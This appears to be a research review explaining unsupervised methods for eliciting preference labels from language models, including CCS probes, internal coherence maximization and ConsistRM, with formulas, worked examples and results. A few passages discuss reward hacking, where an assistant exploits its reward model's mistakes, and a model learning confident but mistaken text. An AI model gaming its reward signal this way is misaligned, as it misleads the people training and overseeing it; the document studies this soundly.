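| Reference | Majority of human judges | Majority of four people |
| Models | Post-trained Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 base |
| Result | F1 of about 0.8 | Accuracy of 53.0% |

The type of probe is unlikely to explain the gap, since the principal component did slightly worse than the CCS loss in the original CCS experiments. The model family can't explain it either, because both studies used Llama 3.1.

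The data probably explain much of CCS's low accuracy on the Alpaca comparisons, which are hard to predict by any method. A Llama model that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels reached 65.5%, and ICM reached 68.0%. In probing studies from 2026, accuracy also depended heavily on the dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif's supervised probes peaked above 75% on Nectar but levelled off at around 60% on HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar 61% on 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs, with a different kind of model. A simple formula based on the length of the replies and the size of the activations got 53.2%. But the difficulty of the data can't be the whole explanation, because ICM scored 15 points higher than CCS on the same comparisons.

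The wording of the pairs might matter too. Maiya and colleagues had the model complete a choice, while Wen and colleagues stated that reply A was better and had the model call the claim true or false. Neither group tried the other's wording.

### The labels the model has already had

The most important difference may be post-training. Wen and colleagues' base models had none. Maiya and colleagues put their tasks as questions, so they used only models that developers had already trained to answer questions, usually with some form of preference learning as well. Their unsupervised probe needs no labels, but the models had already learned from human preferences. MT-Bench compares chatbot answers, as preference training does, so the F1 of 0.8 may partly reflect the judgments of the raters who helped to train these models.

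Galatolo and Beloucif found that supervised probes did about as well on base models as on post-trained ones. The base models hadn't simply memorized the labels, since a probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before the Nectar dataset, still reached 78.3%. Models thus seem to contain information about what people prefer before any preference training.

Labels can guide a supervised probe to a faint feature, but unsupervised methods such as CCS and principal components tend to find whichever contrast is most prominent. Maiya and colleagues saw this difference when they compared layers. Supervised probes improved smoothly, while unsupervised ones jumped from an F1 of about 0.5 to a maximum of about 0.8 at some point in the first half of the model. Post-training could also make a preference prominent without adding much information about it. Consistent with this, Galatolo and Beloucif found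 that the average activations for preferred and rejected replies were up to 40% further apart after post-training.

This evidence is indirect because Galatolo and Beloucif had the model read each reply separately and did not ask it to compare them. A direct test would run one unsupervised probe, with the same wording and comparisons, on a base model and its post-trained version. Neither Maiya and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues did this.

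Post-training may also make some preferences less prominent in a model's activations. Galatolo and Beloucif repeated their analysis on PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many backgrounds. Preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations in base models, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the post-trained versions. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models aligned to one set of preferences can't distinguish another. Similar averages don't quite establish that, because a supervised probe might still separate the replies. But an unsupervised probe depends on prominence, so it could do well on the preferences that developers trained into a model and miss those of other groups.

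## How does internal coherence maximization label a set of comparisons?

In internal coherence maximization, Wen and colleagues turn each comparison into true-or-false claims, then search for labels that the model can predict from one another. People supply the wording of the claims and a simple rule about which labels conflict.

Each pair of replies produces two claims, one for each order. For the necklace question, the first claim would favour reply A and the second reply B. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, describes this set-up for Alpaca, the collection of user requests on which CCS had done badly. When the search ends, one of the two claims should be labelled True and the other False. Developers can then put the labelled claims in a prompt or fine-tune a model on them, as they would with human labels.

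### The score

Suppose 100 claims already have labels, and one of them is the first necklace claim, labelled True. To find out how predictable that label is, Wen and colleagues put the other 99 claims and their labels in the prompt, add the necklace claim at the end, and read off the probability that the model gives to "True". They do the same for each of the 100 claims, leaving out a different one each time. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the set:

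P(D) = Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i, all other labelled claims)

A label with probability 1 adds 0 to this sum, one with probability 0.9 adds −0.105, and one with probability 0.5 adds −0.69. The best possible total is therefore 0.

The other part of the score counts broken rules:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is 1 if the labels of claims i and j conflict, and 0 if they don't. Wen and colleagues describe c as a check on whether two labels are consistent, which could suggest the opposite, and in one of their procedures a value of 1 does mean "consistent". But they subtract the total from the score, so in this formula it has to count conflicts:

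U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets how much predictability matters compared with the rules.

Under the consistency rules, two solutions to the same mathematics problem can't both be labelled True if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be labelled True. Taken literally, the second rule allows both claims to be False. That would be a serious gap, because labelling every claim False would break no rule and could make the labels very predictable to the model. Wen and colleagues close the gap in their worked example by requiring the two claims to have different labels.

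The predictability part resembles cross-validation, which tests a classifier by training it on some of the labelled data and checking its predictions on the rest. A comment on the forum post by Wen and colleagues describes the method as a search for the consistent labels with the best cross-validation result. Developers ordinarily use cross-validation to choose between classifiers for a fixed set of labels, whereas ICM changes the labels and keeps the model fixed.

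The same comment reports a version of the idea for probes, which searches for consistent labels that a linear probe can predict well. Shrivastava and colleagues later compared a probe of this kind with CCS on a few datasets and found that the two did about equally well. They didn't find this very surprising, because a probe predicts left-out labels well when a wide gap separates the two groups of activations, and the confidence term in the CCS loss also favours wide gaps. The two families of methods are therefore more similar than their formulas look when a linear probe makes the predictions.

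### Four claims about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means making the program pass them without solving the problem. The paper's example gives no probabilities, so the table below uses invented ones to show how three ways of labelling the claims would score with α set to 50.

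| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Predictability × 50 | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |

The first row has the sensible labels, but the second row scores higher. Its labels are easy to predict because, after three claims labelled True, a model that continues patterns will predict True for the fourth regardless of its content. The penalty for the contradictions is only 4, because the double sum counts each of the two conflicting pairs once in each direction.

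A larger dataset wouldn't help, since the penalty and the gain in predictability both grow in proportion to the number of claims. If every claim has its opposite in the set, labelling everything True loses one point per claim. That labelling still scores higher than the sensible one if its labels are more probable by a factor of more than e^(1/α). They need to be about 2% more probable when α is 50, and about 5% when α is 20, the lowest value that Wen and colleagues mention. In the example, 0.95 is 5.6% higher than 0.90, which is enough at either value.

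A much heavier penalty would create a different problem. Suppose claim 1 is already in the set, wrongly labeled True, and the search then correctly labels claim 2 True. With a heavy penalty and no way to revise claim 1 at the same time, the search would reject claim 2's correct label because it contradicts claim 1's wrong one. Wen and colleagues report that many inconsistencies remained when they relied on the penalty alone, so they also repair conflicts during the search.

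### The search

Trying every set of labels is impossible. Even if exactly one claim in each pair must be True, 64 pairs of opposite claims can be labeled in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 18 billion billion. Wen and colleagues therefore build up the set of labels gradually, with a procedure inspired by simulated annealing, a search method that usually accepts improvements and sometimes accepts changes for the worse. Accepting worse changes helps it get out of dead ends, and it does so less often as the search continues.

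1. Choose eight claims, label them at random and repair any conflicts.
2. Pick another claim, which may be new or already labelled.
3. Put the other labelled claims in the prompt, and give this claim whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. Repair any conflict that the label causes.
5. Compute the score again. If it has risen, keep the change. If it hasn't, keep the change only with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and T is the current "temperature". Then return to step 2.

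Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between using none and labeling every claim. With no examples to indicate the task, the model performs close to chance. In preliminary experiments, starting with a label on every claim often left the search stuck with poor labels, whether random or the model's own first guesses. A few random labels at least show the model the format, and the search can correct them later because step 2 may return to a claim that already has a label. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

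In step 2, Wen and colleagues make an unlabelled claim much more likely to be picked next, for instance by a factor of 100, if its opposite already has a label. So "reply B is better" tends to come up soon after "reply A is better" enters the set. This makes it hard for a long run of Trues to build up before the rule applies to them.

#### Repairing a conflict

The 2025 version by Wen and colleagues includes a small example of how the search repairs a wrong label. The labelled set contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked True. The search picks "5 + 5 = 10" and labels it True, which conflicts with the first claim. The two obvious ways to restore consistency are to keep "5 + 5 = 8" True and mark "5 + 5 = 10" False, or to do the reverse. The search scores both options and chooses the one with the higher score. Because "3 + 4 = 7" is marked True, the second option should be more predictable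 to a model that can add, and the search then corrects the old label in the same step that adds the new claim.

In the pseudocode for this repair, the search keeps a repair only if it raises the score, a condition missing from the text's description. In the harmlessness example, moving from four Trues to the sensible labels lowers the score from −14.3 to −21.1. Because the search repairs one pair at a time, at least one of the two repairs must lower the score, and the condition would block it. In the text's version, the search selects the best of the consistent options, which would remove both conflicts.

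The rule matters a great deal for comparisons, whichever version one uses. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every item the same label.

#### Accepting a worse score

Even a good new label can lower the score. The score is a sum of logarithms that are never above zero, so a new claim's own term cannot raise it. With α at 50, a label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points. The total rises only if the new claim makes the other labels predictable enough to outweigh that loss. In a large set, a tiny improvement per label can be enough. If 100 other labels go from 0.900 to 0.901 on average, they add 5.6 points together, which is more than the 5.3 lost, so the search accepts the claim outright.

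If the new claim has no effect on the others, its fate depends on the temperature:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n))

Here n is the number of steps so far, 10 is the starting temperature and 0.99 is the cooling rate. The temperature depends on the logarithm of n, so it falls quickly at first and then very slowly, rather than by 1% at each step. The table uses natural logarithms and shows the chance of accepting a label that has probability 0.9 and doesn't change how predictable the other labels are.

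| Step | Temperature | Chance with α = 50 | Chance with α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 59% | 81% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2% | 19% |

The temperature would still be above 1 after several thousand steps, so the lower limit of 0.01 has no practical effect.

The last two columns also show why Wen and colleagues set α the way they do. They always start at 50 because a high value usually gives better labels. If that makes the search reject so many labels that it hardly advances, they lower α to 20 or 30.

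Rejections are not too common. When Wen and colleagues labelled 128 examples, the search took an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on the misconceptions and 3.9 on the mathematics solutions.

### What decides which way round the labels go?

Swapping every True and False label in a set doesn't break any consistency rule. In the harmlessness example, the swapped labels would make lying more harmless than honesty and hacking the tests more harmless than writing correct code. As with CCS, consistency alone can't determine which labeling is correct.

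ICM can still choose between a set of labels and its swapped version, because the model already associates words in the claims, such as "harmless", with some things more than others. It gives True a higher probability for "honesty is more harmless than lying" than for the reverse. This is why the swapped labels got a probability of only 0.6 in the invented example and lost by 81 points. The choice depends entirely on the model's understanding of the word. If a model had learned an unusual sense of "harmless", the search would label the claims by that sense, and the rule would not detect the problem.

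The model's opinion also influences the score less than one might expect, because the score measures each label only given all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares this with another measure of how well a set of labels fits together, the joint probability of the whole set. This is the product of the first label's probability with no other labels in the prompt, the second's given the first, the third's given the first two, and so on.

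Two claims are enough to show the difference. Take claims 2 and 4 from the example, which favour honesty and correct code. Suppose the model gives these (invented) probabilities to the four ways of labelling them:

| Claim 2 | Claim 4 | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.89 |
| False | False | 0.09 |
| True | False | 0.01 |
| False | True | 0.01 |

The model gives two Trues about ten times the joint probability of two Falses. ICM would instead use the probability of each label given the other. If one claim is True, the other is True with probability 0.89/0.90, or about 0.99. If one claim is False, the other is False with probability 0.09/0.10, or 0.90. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities gives 0.98 for the Trues and 0.81 for the Falses. The right answer still scores higher, but only by a factor of about 1.2 instead of ten.

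Two wrong labels can support each other under internal coherence maximization (ICM), because its score evaluates each label given all the others. The joint probability evaluates labels in sequence, each given only the ones before it, so the first wrong label gets no support from the second and the model considers it improbable. Qiu and colleagues connect this to an old dispute in philosophy about reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. Some philosophers allow beliefs to support each other in both directions, and others object that this support is circular.

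The circularity may do little harm when the model strongly favors one label for most claims. In the two-claim example, ICM still picks the right labels, and over a large set even a small advantage per label adds up to many points. The circularity is more worrying if the model readily adapts to the examples it is given. After a hundred swapped labels, a model might treat "True" as meaning "less harmless" and predict the next swapped label almost as confidently as it would the normal one. The score would then barely distinguish the normal labels from the swapped ones, and the outcome could depend on where the search started.

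The circularity comes from adding up the conditional probabilities, since a search can use the same probabilities and still sample labels according to their joint probability. Qiu and colleagues propose one such search, Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a claim and draws a new label for it at random, using the model's probabilities given all the other labels. In the two-claim example, it would spend about 89% of its time at two Trues and 9% at two Falses, matching their joint probabilities. Gibbs sampling is much like ICM's second and third steps, except that ICM always takes the more probable label and then uses the score to decide whether to keep it.

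The theory is also limited by its assumption that the order of the examples makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true of prompts, since a model has to read the examples in some order. They prove their main result, a guarantee about worst-case accuracy, for the joint probability used together with some correct labels. The guarantee doesn't directly cover ICM's own score, which they consider difficult or intractable to analyze formally.

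### What the search costs

Scoring takes a lot of compute because the model has to run on a separate prompt for every labelled claim, and each run is a forward pass. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that every step of the search needs at least one score, and that the labelled set contains about n/2 claims on average as it grows to n. Labelling n claims therefore takes at least about n²/2 forward passes.

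For 256 claims, this is roughly 33,000 passes. For the 2,048 Alpaca examples in the training set, it would be 2.1 million if one search labelled them all. Eight times as much data thus requires 64 times as many passes. The actual compute is higher still, because rejected labels and repairs require additional scores and the prompts get longer as the set grows.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that internal coherence maximization took too much compute to be practical. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took hours on four Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. They compared it with simpler methods that prompt the model with a limited number of examples and never score the whole set, so the compute needed grows only in proportion to the amount of data. One of these methods, which reuses the model's earlier predictions as examples, labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset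 in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with at most 32.

### From prompts to fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues note that long inputs are another difficulty, because all the labelled examples have to fit into the prompt. A single comparison from the data used to train a commercial assistant can be thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) long.

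In the 2025 version, Wen and colleagues dealt with this by using ICM on only a small part of the data. They had nearly 400,000 comparisons from the training data of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. They labelled 6,000 of these with ICM, trained a first reward model on those labels, and used it to label the rest. They then trained the final reward model on the full set. Over 98% of the labels therefore came from the first reward model rather than from ICM's search.

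The 2026 version of the paper adds a variant that replaces the examples in the prompt with fine-tuning. Ideally, one would fine-tune a separate model for each claim, on all the labels except that claim's own. This would take thousands of training runs, so Wen and colleagues leave out a whole group of claims at a time, as in cross-validation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let the base model label every claim without examples, and repair the conflicts.
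2. Divide the claims at random into groups called folds, keeping claims that could conflict in the same fold.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds. Use this copy to relabel the claims in the fold, and repair the conflicts again.
4. Put the new labels together, fine-tune the model on all of them, and start again from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

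Opposite claims stay in the same fold because otherwise a copy trained on "reply A is better: True" could easily infer the label of "reply B is better" without judging either reply. With ten folds, one round of relabelling takes ten fine-tuning runs, and the final model takes one more. The paper's text gives the number of runs as the number of claims divided by the number of folds, but the procedure trains one model per fold. The copies can train at the same time, and each claim needs only one forward pass per round for its new label.

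The variant also repairs conflicts with less computation. For each set of claims that could conflict, it keeps the label the model is most confident about and adjusts the others to fit. Suppose a copy of the model gives "reply A is better" a 70% probability of being True, and "reply B is better" an 80% probability. The model is more confident about the second claim, so the variant keeps that one True and labels the first False.

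For a pair of opposite claims, this in effect labels as True whichever claim the model assigns a higher probability of being true. Like subtracting the means of contrast pairs, this largely cancels a general bias towards "True" or towards the reply named first, but it does not cancel a bias towards long replies.

The variant still aims for mutual predictability, but it never computes the score U or decides whether to accept a change. Each round replaces the old labels with the fine-tuned copies' predictions. The variant starts with the model's first guesses on every claim, one of the starting points from which the original search often got stuck. Retraining may help it avoid getting stuck if the mistakes in those guesses are scattered, because a copy that learns the general pattern from the other folds can correct them. But if the first guesses share a consistent mistake, every copy will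 learn it from the other folds and can repeat it in its own fold.

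## How good are reward models trained on a model's own labels?

One way to test labels from internal coherence maximization (ICM) is to train a model on them and see how often it agrees with people. Wen and colleagues did this on Alpaca with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. They trained it on 2,048 pairs of replies and tested it on 933 others against the majority vote of four people. For comparison, they also trained the model on human labels, with one vote per pair, and on labels from OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o.

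| Source of the training labels | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| One person per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |

ICM's lead over the human labels is 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Results varied by less than a point across three runs, but every run used the same test pairs, and a different sample would have changed the results somewhat. If two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, for instance, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points. So ICM's labels were about as useful here as single human votes, and probably a little more so.

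For truth and mathematics, the experimenters could also train on the correct answers. ICM roughly matched the accuracy this gave, scoring 90.9% on common misconceptions and 77.0% on judging solutions to mathematics problems. Alpaca doesn't allow a similar comparison because its training pairs have only one vote each, so nobody knows how well the same model would have done if it had trained on majority votes.

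Llama's pretraining data may have included these public datasets. Wen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, partly because the base model scores only about 50% on Alpaca and 48% on the mathematics when it gets no examples. This is weak evidence, because a base model without examples often fails to follow the task and could score 50% even if it had been trained on the labels. Contamination is less of a concern in their later experiments, which used private comparisons from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that were not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data.

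### Reward models on RewardBench

Anthropic's comparisons are more complex than Alpaca's and have better human labels. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on these comparisons, with and without the human labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs of replies covering ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the reply labeled as better, so guessing would score 0.5.

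Averages for the reward models trained with ICM rose with both the size of the model and the amount of data:

| Model | 512 unlabelled pairs | 5,000 unlabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

ICM looks best when human labels are scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Part of this gain comes from having about ten times as many pairs, which is a fair advantage if labels are the main expense. Judging by these figures, ICM with only 512 pairs was still ahead for Haiku but about level with human labels for Sonnet.

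Reward models trained on ICM labels did slightly better than those trained on 5,000 human labels for Haiku, but worse on average for Sonnet. The human-supervised Sonnet scored 0.66 on two difficult test sets, the harder chat questions and a debiased set of mathematics problems, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model's existing abilities, since ICM can't elicit an ability the model lacks. But 5,000 comparisons seem too few to teach Sonnet much mathematics, so Sonnet may well have had the ability already. In that case, ICM's search settled on a more prominent sense of "better", and the human labels directed Sonnet to the one the test required.

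The two explanations have different implications for stronger models. Wen and colleagues expect label-free training to work better than training on human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks, because human labels will then be poor. If salience is the problem, greater ability won't necessarily solve it. The advantage shifted towards human labels between Haiku and Sonnet, but two models are too few to show which explanation is right.

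### Two versions of the assistant experiment

A reward model is useful mainly for training an assistant, and claims about how well ICM works for this purpose have become more modest. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that an assistant trained without human labels outperformed a similar one trained with them. The 2026 version of their paper replaces that experiment with a larger one, in which the two assistants performed equally well on average.

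| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| Grader | Reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Against human supervision | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

In the first experiment, ICM's reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench and the human-supervised one scored 72.2%. Both reward models were based on the older Claude 3 Haiku, although the assistants they trained were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wen and colleagues call this mismatch an oversight. Each assistant trained for 20,000 episodes, in which it wrote a reply and its reward model scored it.

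The winning assistant was still much weaker than Anthropic's public release of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that 92% win rate corresponds to a lead of 2.4 points, and the winning assistant's 60% to a lead of 0.4, so replacing the human labels closed about a sixth of the gap to the public model. An early advantage of this size might not last through a full training run.

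The second experiment trained its assistants for more than twelve times as long. The one trained on ICM's labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Apart from the chat result, this fits the RewardBench results for Sonnet, where human labels made the most difference on hard chat and mathematics.

The results don't show why the advantage disappeared, because the base model, the length of training and the grader all changed at once. The RewardBench results suggest that the base model matters, because on Sonnet the reward model trained on ICM labels already scored lower than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, before any assistant was trained.

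In June 2025, Wen and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that label-free training could exceed human supervision "in realistic settings at production scale." As of June 2026, Anthropic's blog summary still described the Haiku assistant as the better one. The newer result is less striking but probably more informative, because it used a stronger model and a training run closer to ordinary practice.

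### A reward model as the judge

In both experiments, one of Anthropic's production reward models graded the assistants' replies. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes how a learned reward model "transfers human judgments into a reusable evaluator." An assistant trained without human labels may therefore have won its comparisons according to a grader that had learned from human judgments.

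Wen and colleagues don't describe how Anthropic trained the Claude 4 Opus reward model, and the company doesn't seem to have published an account elsewhere. Wen and colleagues mention in their forum post that the production dataset for reward modelling had high-quality human labels, which ICM did not use. Anthropic's production reward models probably learned from labels of this kind, possibly alongside judgments from other models.

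If so, the grader could be biased in favour of the human-supervised assistant. Labels from similar annotators following similar instructions should contain similar mistakes. The grader would give a higher score to an assistant that had learned those mistakes, so a tie would understate how well ICM had done.

The bias could also go the other way. A reward model built on Claude inherits some idea of a good reply from Claude's pretraining, and ICM's labels reflect little besides what a model learned in pretraining. If Opus and Sonnet learned from similar text, the grader and the label-free assistant may share preferences that no annotator holds. We can't tell which effect is larger without knowing more about the grader.

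These doubts matter less for mathematics and code, where a program can check many of the answers. They matter most for chat and safety, where ICM's assistant came out ahead. Blind comparisons by people would help there, though human judges have weaknesses too.

In reinforcement learning, an assistant can earn high scores by exploiting its reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. A reader of the forum post by Wen and colleagues worried that a reward model trained on a model's own labels might be overconfident and so especially easy to exploit. The tie after 250,000 episodes is some evidence against this. But if the grader shares a mistake with the reward model, exploiting that mistake also raises the grade.

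### Training on repeated verdicts

Some newer methods look for agreement between a model's repeated verdicts on the same pair, rather than between labels on different pairs as ICM does. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train generative reward models, which write an assessment of two replies and then name the better one. The model is prompted to give two to four criteria, analyze each reply by them, and then give a verdict.

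During training, the model assesses each pair eight times, with some randomness in the wording. To turn the eight verdicts into one label, Liang and colleagues count a verdict for reply A as −1 and a verdict for reply B as +1. They then combine the new verdicts with the labels from earlier passes through the data:

label = sign(average of new verdicts + average of earlier labels)

Suppose the necklace pair was labelled a tie (0) on the first pass and a win for reply B (+1) on the second. The earlier labels average (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. If five of the eight new verdicts favour reply A (−1 each) and three favour B, the new verdicts average (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25. The sum is 0.25, so the label is still B, even though most of the new verdicts were for A. Each verdict for B then gets a reward of 1, and each verdict for A a penalty of 1. If the sum is exactly zero, the pair has no label and the model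 learns nothing from it.

The written assessments most similar to the rest also earn a bonus of 0.1 if their verdict matches the label. To measure similarity, a second model converts each assessment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

A pair's first label is usually final, although Liang and colleagues expect mistakes in the early labels to fade as later passes accumulate. Under their formula, a pair labelled B on the first pass has an earlier average of +1, and even eight new verdicts for A can only cancel it. The pair then has no label on the second pass and could switch to A on the third of the four passes at the earliest.

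The method seems to work because of this stability. Without the earlier labels, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model across five benchmarks fell from 73.5 to 70.4, slightly below its score before any training. Agreement between the labels and human judgments rose from 80% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps. Since one pass through the data takes about 200 steps, some of that rise may come from an already improved model judging pairs for the first time.

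### Did agreement beat human labels?

Liang and colleagues compared the method with several others, including reinforcement learning with rewards based on human labels and another in which the model was rewarded for giving the majority verdict among its own answers. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
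| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method beat reinforcement learning with human labels on both models, and also on Qwen3-14B, by 1.3 points, and Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.6. The four differences average about 1.3 points, while the abstract gives an average gain of 1.5%.

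Only ConsistRM included the bonus for similar assessments, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Without the bonus, ConsistRM was half a point better than human labels on the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.3 points worse on the larger one. The model's own labels were therefore about as good as the human ones, and most of the remaining gain came from the bonus. Developers could add the same bonus to training with human labels, which might restore the human labels' lead.

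On the smaller model, nearly all of the gain over human labels came from one benchmark, JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 56.1%. Liang and colleagues count a JudgeBench verdict as correct only if the model chooses the right reply in both orders, so a model that favours whichever reply comes first scores badly. Under the same rule, accuracy on RewardBench was 69.7% before training, 71.4% with human labels and 74.2% with ConsistRM. The method evidently makes verdicts depend less on the order of the replies, which is useful but different from learning what people prefer.

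The most direct evidence about preferences comes from a benchmark of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. Training on the model's own labels instead of human labels raised accuracy on this benchmark by 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Qwen3-14B. It lowered accuracy by a point for Llama 3.1 8B, to 54.3%, which is not far above guessing.

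Some of these judgments are close. In one RewardBench example, a user asks whether "the NHI" takes a top-down or bottom-up approach. One reply explains that national health insurance systems usually combine the two, while the other assumes the user means Taiwan and answers "bottom-up". The benchmark marks the general reply as better. Before training, the model preferred the reply about Taiwan because it was concrete. After training, it listed much the same strengths and weaknesses but chose the general reply. A user in Taiwan might reasonably have preferred the reply about Taiwan.

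### What ConsistRM had already learned from people

Liang and colleagues describe their training as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the data. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of human-judged comparisons, and removed every pair on which the model agreed with the human label all eight times. This left about 12,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The labels didn't enter the reward, but filtering with them concentrated the training on pairs that the model didn't consistently get right. Someone with only unlabelled comparisons could not apply this filter, because they couldn't tell whether the model's unanimous verdicts were correct.

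The starting models had probably learned from human preferences too. Liang and colleagues don't discuss what preference data Qwen3 or Llama were trained on. But Qwen3-8B scored 70.9 before this training, while following long instructions about criteria and format. That is typical of a post-trained model and hard for a base model without examples. ConsistRM raised the score by 2.6 points. So the experiment is good evidence that agreement can improve a model's existing judgments, but little evidence about whether it could produce them in a base model.

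The sharpening may have a limit. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He et al. (2026) found that reinforcement learning with rewards that come from within the model remains useful on small datasets but has limits when training scales up. They attribute these limits to a "confidence-correctness ceiling". The underlying difficulty is that rewarding agreement among repeated verdicts improves a model only where its more consistent verdicts also tend to be better.

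Liang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they replaced the bonus for similar assessments with one for confident wording. Qwen3-4B's average on RewardBench and JudgeBench fell from 68.2 to about 65.4. They think the model had learned to produce confident but mistaken text. Wrong labels did little damage by comparison. Removing the ones that disagreed with human judgments changed the 8-billion-parameter model's average only from 73.5 to 73.3.

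### Comparisons built from the web

Reward models can also learn without human labels from comparisons built so that the better option is already known. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a text version in which the reward model learns to score the real continuation of a web page above continuations taken from other pages. The model doesn't have to judge the options first, because the page's writer has in effect supplied the preferred answer. However, the real continuation can fit the page better than the others without being helpful.

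Their own version uses pictures with captions. They take a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", make it worse by changing the fence to blue, and train a probe on a vision-language model to score the original higher. This keeps the author and style the same, but about a third of the altered captions are slightly shorter than the originals, and the probes became sensitive to length. On the safety pairs of one benchmark, where length affects the result, a probe on the smallest model scored 99.8% and one on a model four times as large scored 19%. The largest probe scored 72.4% on a benchmark of human preferences, where GPT-4o scored 65.8%. They used labels from another benchmark only to choose the layer.

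These experiments also give a reason for caution in judging any reward model by its benchmark scores. Li and colleagues trained two probes on different sets of altered captions, one with changes that another image model could easily detect and one with changes it found hard to detect. The probes scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points at recognizing descriptions of things that weren't in the picture. They also retrained a probe on a captioning model's own outputs, after an automatic check had marked which ones were accurate. The new probe did worse on the preference benchmarks, but using it to pick the best of 16 captions cut the rate of captions with invented objects by 5.1 points.

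## Which part of the method does the work, and does it replicate?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) puts examples in the prompt, rules out contradictions, reuses earlier labels and scores how well the labels predict one another. Each of these could produce good labels. Wen and colleagues call the score, mutual predictability, the most important term and think it also enforces subtle kinds of consistency that no simple rule could express. Their experiments test this only indirectly, because none of them removes mutual predictability.

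### What the original experiments varied

Removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every claim the same label, which leaves no preferences to train on. Wen and colleagues report that the best runs without the rule were often as good as runs with it, so they think the rule mainly prevents collapses. These results are some evidence for mutual predictability on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a developer would have to throw away nearly every run, although identical labels are at least easy to notice without an answer key.

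Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels, when put in a prompt, always did substantially better than randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. They ran this test to check whether Llama simply tolerates wrong labels on these benchmarks, in which case any roughly correct set would do. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. Suppose 30% of the labels in both sets are wrong. Random errors fall on easy and hard pairs alike, so some of them contradict judgments that are easy for the model. ICM's errors should fall mostly on pairs where the model's judgment differs from the reference label, so the whole set still illustrates one concept.

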